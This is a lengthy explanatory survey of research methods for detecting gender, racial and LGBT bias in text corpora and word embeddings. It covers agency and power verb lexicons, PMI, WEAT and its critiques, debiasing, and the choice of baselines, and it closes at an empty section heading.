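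In the narration, men were more often the subjects of high-agency verbs and of verbs that give the subject power. When a character's high-agency score rose by one standard deviation (a common unit of spread), the odds that the character was a woman fell by about 61%. For example, a 35% chance of being a woman would drop to about 17%. The same increase in the score for verbs that give the subject power was associated with about 37% lower odds, and for low-agency verbs with about 32% higher odds. These results held when the researchers controlled for genre and for differences between films.

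In the narration, women were not clearly more likely than men to be the subject of verbs like "implore", which give the subject less power than the object. The scriptwriters seem to have given women fewer commanding actions but not noticeably more pleading ones. In the dialogue, the use of these verbs did differ between women and men, and women also hedged more while men gave more orders.

The verb scores capture differences that the simpler and better-known Bechdel test misses. A film passes that test if it has two named women who talk to each other about something other than a man. Among the 324 films with a known result, 42% failed. Films in which women spoke with high agency were less likely to pass, perhaps because their powerful women mostly talk to men. *Sherlock Holmes* (2009) fails, although it has a scene in which two muggers confront Irene Adler and she overcomes them and robs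 one. *Frozen* passes, but in its Wikipedia plot summary Elsa gets many high-power and high-agency verbs, while Anna, also a protagonist, gets far fewer.

### Missing verbs, lost people and shifting meanings

Film narration is fairly easy to analyze because much of it consists of short sentences about people doing things, but news is harder. Field and colleagues collected 27,602 articles published between November 2017 and May 2018 that mentioned #MeToo, the movement in which women publicly accused powerful men of sexual harassment and assault. The existing lexicons covered fewer than 30% of the verbs in these articles. Verbs without an entry don't count toward a person's score, so the score can depend on a small and possibly untypical part of what is written about them.

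The software also missed most of the people. In ten of the articles, a human reader found 28 people and organisations that came up at least three times, while the software found four. Reporters use "she" or "the woman" more often for an anonymous accuser than for a senator, so the software may well miss some people more often than others.

A verb can also carry opposite implications in different sentences. Rashkin and colleagues asked workers about sentences such as "the student deserves an opportunity" and "the boy deserves punishment", then averaged the answers into one entry for "deserve". Field and colleagues went back to the original answers and found that workers agreed much more about a particular sentence than about the verb in general, so much of the apparent disagreement between workers came from differences in context.

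They solved this by scoring each occurrence of a verb separately. They used contextual embeddings, which give a word a different list of numbers in each sentence. For every verb in the lexicon, they averaged these lists over all its occurrences in the articles and trained a classifier to predict the verb's label from that average. They then applied the classifier to single occurrences, including those of verbs not in the lexicon, so "push" can get one score in "she pushed him away" and another in a sentence about pushing society to find better words.

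To test the scores, two people read 30 articles and ranked the people and organisations in them by power. The researchers then took 49 pairs from these rankings and checked how often each method picked out the more powerful member:

| Method | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Original lexicon | 57.1% (28 of 49) |
| Counting how often each name appears | 59.1% (29 of 49) |
| Context-sensitive scores | 71.4% (35 of 49) |

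Neither of the two readers alone matched the combined ranking more than 83.7% of the time, so 71.4% is respectable. The original lexicon did no better than counting names, and not much better than chance. But 49 pairs is a very small test, and both readers found the ranking hard. One consistently treated institutions such as the *New York Times* as powerful, and the other did the opposite.

According to the context-sensitive scores, press coverage of #MeToo was generally sympathetic to women who came forward, and the least favourable portrayals were all of accused men. However, the names with the highest power scores included the movement itself, Congress, Twitter, a judge and two male politicians, but no individual woman. Four of the five names with the lowest power scores were women who had accused a man of sexual misconduct.

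This may partly reflect accurate reporting. When a woman describes an assault, she describes a moment in which someone else had power over her, and an article that gave her the powerful verbs would be false. Field and colleagues acknowledge that fact and bias are hard to separate here, but they also show where reporters have a choice. The actress Rose McGowan and the broadcaster Leeann Tweeden both accused prominent men, but McGowan scored higher on power. The sampled articles on Tweeden retold what had happened to her, while those on McGowan quoted what she had since said and described what she had done about it.

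### One life in three languages

Researchers can separate facts from wording better by comparing several accounts of the same events. Wikipedia has many such accounts because separate groups of volunteers write its language editions. Training corpora also routinely include Wikipedia.

*Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (Park, Yan and colleagues, 2020) begins with a sentence about the mathematician Alan Turing. Britain prosecuted him for being gay in 1952, and he then underwent hormone injections. In the English article he "accepted" the injections, in the Spanish one he "chose" them, and in the Russian one he "preferred" them. The English verb suggests that he had little control, while the other two make the injections sound like his own free decision.

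To measure such differences, the researchers first needed labels in each language. They took 300 common verbs in each of English, Spanish and Russian, found three typical phrases for each verb in news articles, and had people from countries where the language is spoken judge them. They could then measure the errors in simpler lexicons. Using one label per verb instead of three changed 29% of the English power labels. When they used the English labels for translated verbs, the labels differed from those of the local judges for 38% of the Russian verbs and 51% of the Spanish ones.

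Park and colleagues then trained classifiers on the new labels and applied them to the biographies of 1,340 LGBT people. They matched each person with a similar one who was not LGBT, because Russian verbs might give everyone less power than English verbs do. In English, the LGBT people scored higher than their matches on power, agency and sentiment. In Russian, they scored lower on all three. They also scored lower in Spanish, but only the difference in agency was statistically reliable. All three editions covered the same people, so their lives cannot explain why the direction changed.

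Two articles can also give a person different scores because they describe different events. The Russian article on the activist Cleve Jones described how news of the AIDS epidemic startled him, and how two attackers tried to kill him after he disclosed that he had HIV. The English article left this out and concentrated on projects he had started or worked on, such as the AIDS Memorial Quilt. This choice of events is the main reason Jones gets a lower score in Russian. To fix the imbalance, an editor would have to add his achievements to the Russian article, since changing the verbs would do little.

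The classifiers were also not very accurate. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the best scored between 42 and 47 for power. The researchers recommend using them to find articles for a person to read, and advise against drawing conclusions from the classifiers' output alone.

### Both sides of a war

In the largest study of this kind, *Framing War Across Languages*, Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) analysed 16,058 Wikipedia articles from 20 language editions, covering 2,542 battles in 158 wars since 1900. They translated the non-English articles into English, and the English articles into Spanish and back, so that machine translation would affect every edition. They then ran the text through Riveter, which they modified to keep each scored verb with its subject, object and original sentence. For each battle, they compared how an edition portrayed the side that spoke its language with how it portrayed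 the enemy.

Only some language editions made their own side look stronger than the enemy, though a simple theory of bias would predict that all of them would. Japanese, Hebrew and Russian gave their own side more power and agency, and English gave its own side more agency. Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese did the reverse. In these three editions, sentences that gave their own side high scores were often about resisting and defending, while those that gave it low scores were often about failing or being unable to do something.

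One explanation is that the scores partly reflect who won, since even an honest account of a defeat will contain many sentences in which the enemy captures, surrounds and destroys. The more battles a language's side had won, the larger the power gap in its favour (a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Japan's side won 61% of its battles in the data, against 31% for the Arabic-speaking sides.

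Victory doesn't seem to explain all the differences between languages, though. The researchers also compared individual articles, holding constant the battle's outcome and several measures of how people had edited the page. The gap in favour of a language's own side was still 0.34 points larger in Japanese than in English, and 0.40 points smaller in Vietnamese, on a scale where each side's score runs from −1 to 1. These differences could come from national memory, the sources available in each language or who edits the pages, but the researchers cannot tell which from this study. The editions closely resembled one another on wars in which their speakers took no part.

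Translating everything into English looks risky after what Park and colleagues found about borrowed labels. Xia and Gomez-Zara checked their translations by repeating the main analysis with a second translation service, which gave consistent results. They also asked native speakers to judge 50 scored verbs in each of four languages. For power, the lexicon matched the judges on 68% of the English items and on 74% to 78% of the Japanese, Chinese and Arabic ones. For agency, the figures were 64% for English and 69% to 76% for the rest. Translation did not visibly reduce accuracy, but the lexicon disagreed with the judges on about a third of the English items, which had not been translated. Errors that affect both sides of a battle equally would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one, so the broad pattern may still hold. The sentiment scores are less reliable. In English they matched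 the judges' view of the subject only 29% of the time, so the finding that Russian articles portray their own side more positively should carry little weight.

### Scoring whole sentences

A lexicon of verbs can detect little of the woman's power in "she was the youngest head of department in the firm's history", because only the nouns and adjectives convey it. A classifier that takes the whole sentence as input can use those words.

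*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that other researchers trained on labelled sentences from biographies. The classifier labels a sentence as agentic if it describes independence, goals or achievement, and as communal if it describes warmth, cooperation or relationships. It labelled 92% of test sentences correctly. A text's score is the share of its sentences labelled agentic, so a 20-sentence essay with 12 agentic sentences scores 0.6.

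The researchers first had a language model, Llama 3.3, write career plans for imaginary students, using pairs of biographies that differed only in name and pronouns. With a neutral instruction, the plans for men averaged 0.610 and those for women 0.591, a difference small enough to be chance. This also suggests that the words "he" and "she" alone do not shift the classifier's scores much. The researchers then told the model to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs. The average for men rose only slightly, to 0.631, while the average for women fell to 0.288, which in a 20-sentence plan is a drop from about 12 agentic sentences to about 6.

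Next, 123 university students wrote career plans themselves, each for one of the biographies:

| Help with writing | Plans for men | Plans for women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 |
| Neutral model | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 |
| Biased model | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 |

Students working with the biased model wrote less agentic plans for women, and none of them reported noticing anything unusual in its suggestions. Students who worked alone also described men as more agentic, so some of the pattern existed without the model. The separate averages for men and women matter as well as the gap, because an editor who saw only the gap of 0.242 might try to tone down the descriptions of men, when the problem is in the descriptions of women.

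Because the researchers asked for the bias, the experiment doesn't measure what the model had learned from its training corpus. The classifier's definition of agency is also narrower than the one Sap and colleagues used. It must label every sentence either agentic or communal, though many are both. For example, "She set up a support group for new nurses" describes both initiative and care. If women's biographies contain more sentences like this than men's, and the classifier tends to label them communal, it will understate those women's agency.

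### Who echoes whom

The methods so far measure how a writer describes people. Power also appears in how people speak to one another, which forum threads and court transcripts record.

One sign of power is language coordination, the tendency to echo the style of the person one is answering. It appears in small words that people choose with little thought, such as articles and pronouns. Suppose a clerk uses a quantity word like "many" or "some" in 20% of all replies to the manager, but in 30% of replies to messages in which the manager has just used one. The clerk's coordination towards the manager for this type of word is the difference, 10 percentage points. The researcher calculates the manager's coordination towards the clerk separately, because the two can differ widely.

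In *Echoes of power* (2011), Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues proposed that people echo the language style of the person they are talking to more the less power they have relative to that person. Earlier evidence was limited; one study of style had used 15 Watergate transcripts in which the only speakers were Richard Nixon and three aides. A respectable theory also predicted the opposite, on the grounds that people of high status want to be understood and so adapt to their listeners. The researchers studied discussions between Wikipedia editors and arguments before the US Supreme Court, and found that less powerful people did echo more.

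If sociable people echo everyone and are also more or less likely to rise to powerful positions, a comparison of high and low ranks will confuse the effect of personality with the effect of power. The researchers therefore also followed people whose power changed, such as editors who became Wikipedia administrators. Someone's personality is unlikely to change on the day of a promotion, so a shift in how much they echo others is better evidence of an effect of power.

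Another sign is how respectfully a person with power speaks to others. In 2017 Rob Voigt and colleagues published a study of body-camera transcripts from police traffic stops in Oakland, California. People rated how respectful a sample of the officers' remarks were. The researchers then trained a model to predict the ratings from features such as apologies, thanks and formal titles, and applied it to the remaining remarks. Officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white ones, even after the researchers accounted for the officer's race, the seriousness of the offence, and the place and outcome of the stop. Hardly any remark would have stood out as offensive on its own, and the pattern became visible only across many stops.

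Both methods require knowing who is speaking to whom and something about their rank or race. Court and police records contain this information, but most web pages in a training corpus do not.

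## What do word associations across billions of words show?

A simpler method needs only the text, without labelled verbs or known speakers. Researchers count which words appear near each other and compare the counts for different groups. For example, they might check whether "engineer" appears near "she" less often than chance would predict.

### Comparing counts with chance

Raw counts of how often two words appear together are misleading, because a common word like "he" appears near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing each count with the count expected by chance.

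Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 sentences. "Engineer" occurs in 1,000 of them and "she" in 100,000, which is a tenth. If the two words were unrelated, "she" would also appear in about a tenth of the "engineer" sentences, or 100, but it appears in only 40.

**PMI(engineer, she) = log₂(40 / 100) = log₂(0.4) ≈ −1.3**

A score of 0 means the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, +1 means twice as often, and −1 means half as often. The formula is log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ], where p(x) and p(y) are the shares of sentences containing each word and p(x, y) is the share containing both.

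To measure a gender gap, the researcher also needs the score for "he", because the −1.3 for "she" may only reflect that sentences about engineers contain few pronouns of any kind. If "he" occurs in 200,000 sentences and appears with "engineer" in 300 of them, where chance predicts 200, its score is +0.6, about 1.9 higher than the score for "she". Put as percentages, 0.04% of "she" sentences and 0.15% of "he" sentences mention an engineer, so the first share is about 27% of the second. The comparison accounts for "he" being twice as common as "she".

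Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, applied this calculation to English Wikipedia, using eight words for each gender instead of one pronoun. They found "nurse" 3.7 times as likely to appear near the women's words as near the men's. They also showed how to calculate the ratio's margin of error, which depends mostly on the smallest counts. For the engineer example, the 95% range runs from 19% to 37%. With a corpus a tenth the size, and counts of 4 and 30, it would run from 9% to 76%, and the researcher could conclude little more than that the ratio is below one.

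In an early study, *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text*, Herdağdelen and Baroni (2011) used direct counts to measure how strongly phrases for actions, such as "catch football" and "pick berry", were associated with men or women. On Twitter, they counted how often men and women (guessed from first names) used each phrase, and in two billion words of British web pages, they looked at the pronouns and names around it. They compared the results with people's ratings of 441 actions. The raters thought "enjoy power" rather masculine, "get assistance" rather feminine and "resolve problem" neutral. The correlation between the counts and the ratings was 0.47, so word counts capture a fair part, but far from all, of what people expect of men and women.

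Direct counting detects associations only between words that appear near each other. If a corpus uses "she" near "midwife" but never near "obstetric nurse", the count for the second pair is zero, even though the two jobs appear in similar sentences. Word embeddings avoid this problem by representing words according to the contexts they appear in, so words used in similar contexts have similar representations.

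### How a word becomes 300 numbers

Embeddings rely on the idea that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) illustrate this in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* with the sentence "Each morning, Joe boiled water in the balak for tea." A reader who has never seen the word "balak" can guess that it means something like "kettle", because "boiled", "water" and "tea" also appear around "kettle".

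Word2vec, a widely used program, starts by giving every word a list of, say, 300 random numbers. It then moves through the corpus and adjusts the lists of words that appear close together so that they match slightly better. It also draws some pairs of words at random and adjusts their lists to match slightly worse. After billions of adjustments, the degree of match between two words is roughly their PMI minus a constant. GloVe, another common method, starts from a table of co-occurrence counts and produces similar results. An embedding is therefore a compressed version of the co-occurrence counts.

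The compression makes embeddings useful. A vocabulary of two million words has trillions of possible pairs, and 300 numbers per word can't store them all separately. Words that share many neighbours end up with similar numbers, even if they rarely appear together. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, give the example of "Toronto" and "Melbourne", which are close because people write similar things about both cities.

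Researchers usually measure closeness with cosine similarity, which represents each word's list of numbers as an arrow and depends only on the angle between two arrows. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. In the embeddings that Bailey and colleagues used, "scientist" scores 0.767 with "researcher", 0.204 with "smart" and 0.036 with "instead".

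### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Science*, 2017) made embeddings a standard tool for finding bias. Its Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys as fast as they can. Most people are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of association. WEAT replaces speed with cosine similarity between word embeddings.

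It needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. For each target word w:

**s(w) = average cosine of w with A − average cosine of w with B**

**effect size = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words**

Suppose X is "engineer" and "mechanic", Y is "nurse" and "librarian", A is a list of male words and B is a list of female words. If "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.30 to the male words and 0.20 to the female words, its s is 0.10. If s is 0.06 for "mechanic", −0.12 for "nurse" and −0.04 for "librarian", the averages are 0.08 for X and −0.08 for Y. Dividing the difference, 0.16, by the standard deviation of all four scores, 0.086, gives an effect size of 1.86, where the maximum is 2. To get a p-value, the researcher shuffles the target words between X and Y many times and checks how often a random split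 gives a difference at least as big.

The same three researchers had circulated a draft with full word lists a year earlier, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They used GloVe embeddings that its makers had trained on 840 billion words of web text. Some of the results were:

| More strongly linked | Than | To | Effect size |
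|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Insects | Pleasant over unpleasant words | 1.50 |
| European American names | African American names | Pleasant over unpleasant words | 1.41 |
| Men's names | Women's names | Career over family words | 1.81 |
| Science words | Arts words | Male over female words | 1.24 |

They also scored 50 occupation words by how strongly the embedding associated each with women. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in the US. The same embedding reflected a harmless preference for flowers, a prejudice about names and, fairly accurately, the share of women in different jobs.

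These effect sizes describe lists of words, so they can't be meaningfully compared with the ones psychologists get from people, as the three researchers warned. They also wrote that they had found every bias they looked for. That may show how thoroughly language carries prejudice, but it also raises the question of whether the test could ever find no bias.

### Is a "person" a man?

Bailey and colleagues used embeddings to look for markedness across a whole language. If writers treat men as the default human beings, words like "person", "someone" and "humanity" should appear in contexts more like those of "he" and "man" than those of "she" and "woman". No single sentence could show this pattern, because a sentence like "someone left an umbrella" doesn't indicate gender.

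Researchers compared 30 words for people with 38 words for women and 36 for men, using embeddings trained on 630 billion words from Common Crawl. For each word for people, they averaged its similarity to the men's words and, separately, to the women's words. The similarity to the men's words was higher by 0.017 on average, which is an effect size of 0.47 relative to the spread of the scores, medium by convention. Common trait words such as "extroverted" were also closer to the men's words, with smaller effect sizes (0.29 for a list of 538 traits and 0.19 for a list of 178), and so were 252 verbs for things people do (0.26).

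Words for women were closer to traits that raters considered typical of women, such as compassion, than to traits they considered typical of men, such as bravery. Words for men were about equally close to both sets of traits.

WEAT would have missed this, because it subtracts one difference from another. Two invented sets of similarities show the problem:

| | Women and "compassionate" | Women and "brave" | Men and "compassionate" | Men and "brave" | Difference of differences |
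|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only women stereotyped | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Both stereotyped | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The final number is the same, even though the stereotype in the first row affects only women. When Bailey and colleagues ran WEAT on their own data, they got the familiar result, which did not show the asymmetry.

### Abstract words lean male

Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, asked whether words that have nothing to do with people still carry gender associations. They started from existing surveys in which people had rated about 40,000 English words and 63,000 phrases from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). A word is concrete if people can perceive what it refers to, so "rock" is concrete and "justice" is abstract. This scale differs from the linguistic category model,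 which ranks ways of describing a person's behaviour.

To measure gender, they took five word pairs (man/woman, him/her, he/she, male/female, boy/girl), subtracted the female word's embedding from the male word's in each pair, and averaged the results. The average is a direction from female to male, and a term's score is the cosine between its embedding and that direction. They did this in 12 models, from word2vec and GloVe to a current commercial embedding model from OpenAI.

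In all 12 models, terms more strongly associated with men tended to be ones that people had rated as more abstract. The average correlation between masculinity and concreteness was −0.174. The most feminine tenth of terms had an average concreteness of 3.42, against 2.83 for the most masculine tenth. For single words, the correlation was only −0.085, and in one model it ran slightly the other way. For phrases it was −0.252, but about half of that came from the frequency, length and grammatical type of the words in them.

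The pattern also appeared within most subject areas after the researchers removed words for people and words such as "waitress". In 33 of 35 areas, the most abstract third of the words was more male-associated than the most concrete third, although the difference was statistically reliable in only 15. Among communication verbs, "crying", "singing" and "whisper" were at the concrete, female end, and "justify", "condone" and "vindicate" were at the abstract, male end.

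These tendencies are weak. A correlation of −0.174 means that gender accounts for about 3% of the variation in concreteness, and for single words the figure is under 1%. If the scores followed a bell curve and someone picked two terms at random, the more abstract one would be the more male-associated about 56% of the time, or 53% for single words. Nobody could notice a difference that small while reading. It could still matter in a corpus of trillions of words, but the study doesn't show that it causes harm.

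Verbs and adverbs were more male-associated than nouns for things. Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan connect this with the stereotype that men act, which would fit the higher agency of men in film scripts. Abstractness can't fully explain the pattern, because adjectives and nouns for events are also abstract but had no male lean. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (Sabir and Sharma, 2025) offers some weak support for the difference between verbs and nouns. Sabir and Sharma had ChatGPT write sentences such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by him/her" and measured which pronoun the noun and the verb were more associated with. Nouns leaned female with all five embeddings they tried. They conclude that verbs lean male, but their main results showed this with only three of the five embeddings, and by small margins.

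Both studies measure models, so they give only indirect evidence about the text. Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan did not count how often "justify" appears near "he" in any corpus. For some of the models, nobody outside the companies that built them could do so, because the training text is not public. Since 12 models agree, the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. But the models learned from overlapping web text by related methods, so they could share a fault.

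The study includes two checks outside these models' training text, but both are weaker evidence than they seem. In one, people had typed the first words that came to mind for some 11,000 cue words. More abstract cues tended to draw more masculine answers (the correlation between concreteness and masculinity was −0.18). However, the same 12 models produced the gender scores for those answers. If the models wrongly rate abstract words as male, and people answer abstract words with other abstract words, the same pattern would appear. The other check used about 11 million pictures from Google Images. Abstract search terms returned a higher share of male faces, with a correlation of −0.22, but that figure counts every term without any faces as 0% male. Among terms with at least one face, the correlation weakens to −0.07.

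### Gender bias in shuffled text

Researchers can test a measure of bias by running it on text that cannot contain any. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia five times. Every word kept its frequency but lost its context, so "nurse" appeared near "she" only as often as chance would predict. They trained word2vec and GloVe embeddings on the shuffled text and measured each word's association with gender by cosine similarity, as WEAT does.

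The measure still found bias. Common words scored as male with both programs, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. With GloVe, rare words scored as female. Valentini and colleagues think this happens because embeddings record how frequent a word is as well as what surrounds it. In Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times, so a very common word resembles "he" partly because it is common.

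Ethayarajh and colleagues had already proved that cosine similarity can go wrong in this way. To get a cosine, a program multiplies two words' lists of numbers together and divides by the length of each word's arrow, and more frequent words tend to have arrows of a different length. Suppose "door" matches "male" and "female" equally well, with a product of 6 for each. If the arrows for "door", "male" and "female" have lengths of 2, 10 and 12, the cosines are 0.30 with "male" and 0.25 with "female", so "door" looks masculine. The error disappears only if the two gender words are equally common.

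As a fix, Valentini and colleagues favour going back to PMI. On the shuffled text, PMI scores showed no clear relation to word frequency, though they leaned slightly male throughout. But PMI misses synonyms and becomes noisy for rare words, so researchers have to write longer word lists.

### Whose list of words?

All these methods depend on word lists that somebody chose. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists from 18 highly cited studies of bias. A list for domestic work included "mom", which builds in the association between women and housework that a researcher might want to test. A list for ugliness included "fat", "chubby" and "wrinkled". A list of surnames for Black people and a list for white people both contained "Harris" and "Robinson". Seven of the 18 studies had reused lists from earlier bias research, sometimes on very different kinds of text.

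Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list matters by measuring how close words for women are to unpleasant words, using six published lists of words for women. In embeddings trained on reviews of romance novels, the results were similar for all six lists. In embeddings trained on reviews of history books and biographies, they varied widely, which a researcher using only one list would not have seen. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the analysis and reproduced most of the results.

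The remedies are simple but take some work. Researchers can explain where each word list came from, run the analysis with several lists and show how far the results differ. Bailey and colleagues did something similar by repeating every analysis with one word left out at a time. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) adds that many studies use no neutral words for comparison. If "carpet" and "Tuesday" are as close to the unpleasant words as a group's names are, the result for the names is weak evidence of bias.

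### An effect size that is always 2

WEAT's effect size can also make a small difference look large. It divides the difference between the two lists' average scores by the spread of all the scores, so it measures how cleanly the lists separate, not how far apart they are. If every score in the engineer and nurse example were a tenth as large, the effect size would still be 1.86.

Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that with one word in each list, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference, because the standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them. They could then get whatever result they wanted by changing the gender words. "Door" was significantly more male than "curtain" when they used "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they used "man" and "woman". Published studies use longer lists, which makes such reversals harder to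 produce, but a very small difference in similarity can still give a large effect size.

Their replacement is the relational inner product association (RIPA). Like Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan's method, it takes the direction from one gender word to the other and measures how far a word lies along that direction, but it doesn't divide by the length of the word's arrow. For one pair of gender words, x and y, in word2vec, a word w's score should be a fixed multiple of the logarithm of p(w | x) / p(w | y), the comparison of "she" and "he" sentences from the engineer example. RIPA has no significance test, because the embedding doesn't record how many co-occurrences each score is based on.

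The link to counts let Ethayarajh and colleagues compare what was in Wikipedia with what the embedding made of it. Negative scores are female and positive ones male:

| Word | In the corpus | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |

For 68 stereotyped words, the strength of the gender association rose from 0.253 in plain counts to 0.450 in the embedding, while for 200 neutral words chosen at random it hardly changed on average. The female association of "nurse" became more than five times as strong as the counts justify, and the gender association of "architect" reversed. This is probably because the embedding program pulls together words with similar neighbours, so "nurse" moves towards female words that appear in similar contexts as well as those that appear near it. Researchers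 diagnosing the corpus itself should therefore check striking embedding scores against plain counts.

### Bias that survives removal

In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to remove gender from a word embedding. They estimated a gender direction from pairs like "man" and "woman", then subtracted the part of each word's vector that lay along that direction. Afterwards, "nurse" was no closer to "woman" than to "man", and a test along the gender direction gave zero.

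In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg argued that such methods hide the bias without removing it. After the procedure, a program could still sort words into a male and a female group. For example, subtracting the gender direction changes how "nurse" relates to "she" but may leave "nurse" close to "receptionist" and "hairdresser", so a program that groups words by similarity would still put the three together.

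Ethayarajh and colleagues agree about the result, but they proved that, under certain conditions, the subtraction works perfectly for the pairs used to define gender. It is not guaranteed to work for other pairs, because a handful of pairs does not capture everything that text associates with gender. A word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still lean towards "policeman" over "policewoman".

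One proposed repair, in *Probabilistic Bias Mitigation in Word Embeddings* (2019), takes the 500 most male and 500 most female words and checks which of them are neighbours of a given word. An even mix gives a score of 0.5, and neighbours of only one kind give 0 or 1. RIPA can't do this because, as *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) points out, it scores words one at a time, while an indirect stereotype is a pattern across many words that may each look acceptable.

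The same problem affects attempts to clean a corpus. Suppose someone edits the text until "nurse" appears equally often with "she" and "he". "Nurse" will still appear near "caring", "gentle" and "bedside", and if those words keep appearing near "she" elsewhere, a program can still learn to associate "nurse" with "she". A low bias score also doesn't guarantee fair software. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared bias scores for embeddings with bias in programs built on them and found no reliable relation.

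### Which findings hold up

The link between occupations and gender is the most secure. Valentini and colleagues repeated the comparison with US employment figures in 2021, using Wikipedia and three measures. The correlation was 0.71 with each of two embeddings and 0.69 with PMI, which avoids both the frequency problem and WEAT's effect size. With PMI, most individual occupations also had a statistically reliable lean toward one gender. A shuffling test on the embedding scores confirmed a lean for only two occupations, because lists of eight gender words are too short for the test.

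The direction of the finding about African American names holds, but its size is doubtful. The long list of unpleasant words contains "jail" and "poverty", so news about real inequality could produce part of the effect. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tried a shorter list without those words on names from a study of job applications, and the effect size fell only from 1.50 to 1.28. They also found large effects with a different embedding, trained on news. The weak point is word frequency, because several African American names were so rare in the corpus that the researchers had to drop them, and nobody had matched the pleasant and unpleasant words for frequency.

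Bailey and colleagues' result holds when the word lists change. It also appeared with GloVe, in a corpus of medical text, and when words like "he" that can refer to people in general were left out. It is less clear whether the result would hold up under the shuffling test, because "people" and "someone" are very common words, and embeddings rate such words as male even in random text. Bailey and colleagues answer that their words for men were not significantly more frequent than their words for women in Common Crawl. This makes a frequency effect less likely, but a test on a few dozen words per list could miss a real difference. Running the same analysis on shuffled Common Crawl text would show how much of the 0.017 gap comes from frequency alone.

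Word frequency is less likely to explain the male lean of abstract words, since controlling for it left the correlation for single words almost unchanged. The lean also appeared in Dutch, Estonian, Mandarin and Persian, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.27, although Estonian and Persian don't have separate words for "he" and "she". The evidence best supports a small but real tendency in the models. To show that the text has it too, researchers would have to count how often abstract and concrete words appear near words for men and women in a corpus that is open to inspection.

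## How is biased wording told apart from real differences between people?

In the English Wikipedia, a biography that mentions a divorce is 4.4 times more likely to be about a woman than about a man. *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (2015) reports similar figures, from 4.2 to 4.8, for five other language editions. Editors may find a woman's marriages more worth mentioning than a man's. But if more of the women are actresses, and the press follows actors' marriages closely, even fair editors will have more women's divorces to report. The women may also have divorced more often. Treating everyone alike would close the gap if editors cause it, but not if differences in occupations or lives do.

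Occasionally two articles describe the same event, so differences between the people's lives can't explain differences in how the articles present it. The actors Loretta Young and Grant Withers eloped in 1930. Sun and Peng (2021), in *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, found the elopement under "Career" in her Wikipedia article and under "Personal Life" in his. Usually, though, researchers compare different people, and their conclusion then depends on the baseline, which is whatever they compare the text with.

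### One text, four verdicts

A hypothetical encyclopedia has 1,000 articles about women and 1,000 about men. It mentions divorce in 20% of the articles about women and 10% of those about men.

| Baseline | Women's articles expected to mention a divorce | Verdict on the actual 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Even split: the same rate as for men | 10% | Twice as many as expected |
| Census: women in the country are 1.1 times as likely as men to have divorced | 11% | Nearly twice as many |
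| Recorded events: by court records, the women in the encyclopedia are twice as likely as the men in it to have divorced | 20% | As expected |
| Matched texts: the rate in articles about men with the same jobs and ages as the women | 19% | About as expected |

A reader who saw all four rows would probably conclude that many of the women had jobs in which divorce is common, and that the writers treated women and men much alike. Given only the even split or the census, the reader would call the encyclopedia biased.

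Comparing a text with an even split between groups needs no outside data, but it assumes that the groups should be represented equally. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports that female nouns and pronouns outnumber male ones in one post-training dataset. Measured against an even split, that dataset favours women, regardless of what it says about them. Census figures describe the general population, so they are a poor baseline for an encyclopedia, which covers few ordinary people. Records of events come closest to what happened, but most things go unrecorded, and police or court records can be biased themselves. Matched texts, which describe similar people, need no such records, but they show only whether writers treat those people alike.

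Researchers face the same problem in real studies. Wikipedia has more articles about women than *Encyclopaedia Britannica* does. But with Britannica as the baseline, articles about women are missing from Wikipedia more often than articles about men, as *(Weitergeleitet von Journalistin)* (2017) recounts from earlier research.

### Why text is full of murders and plane crashes

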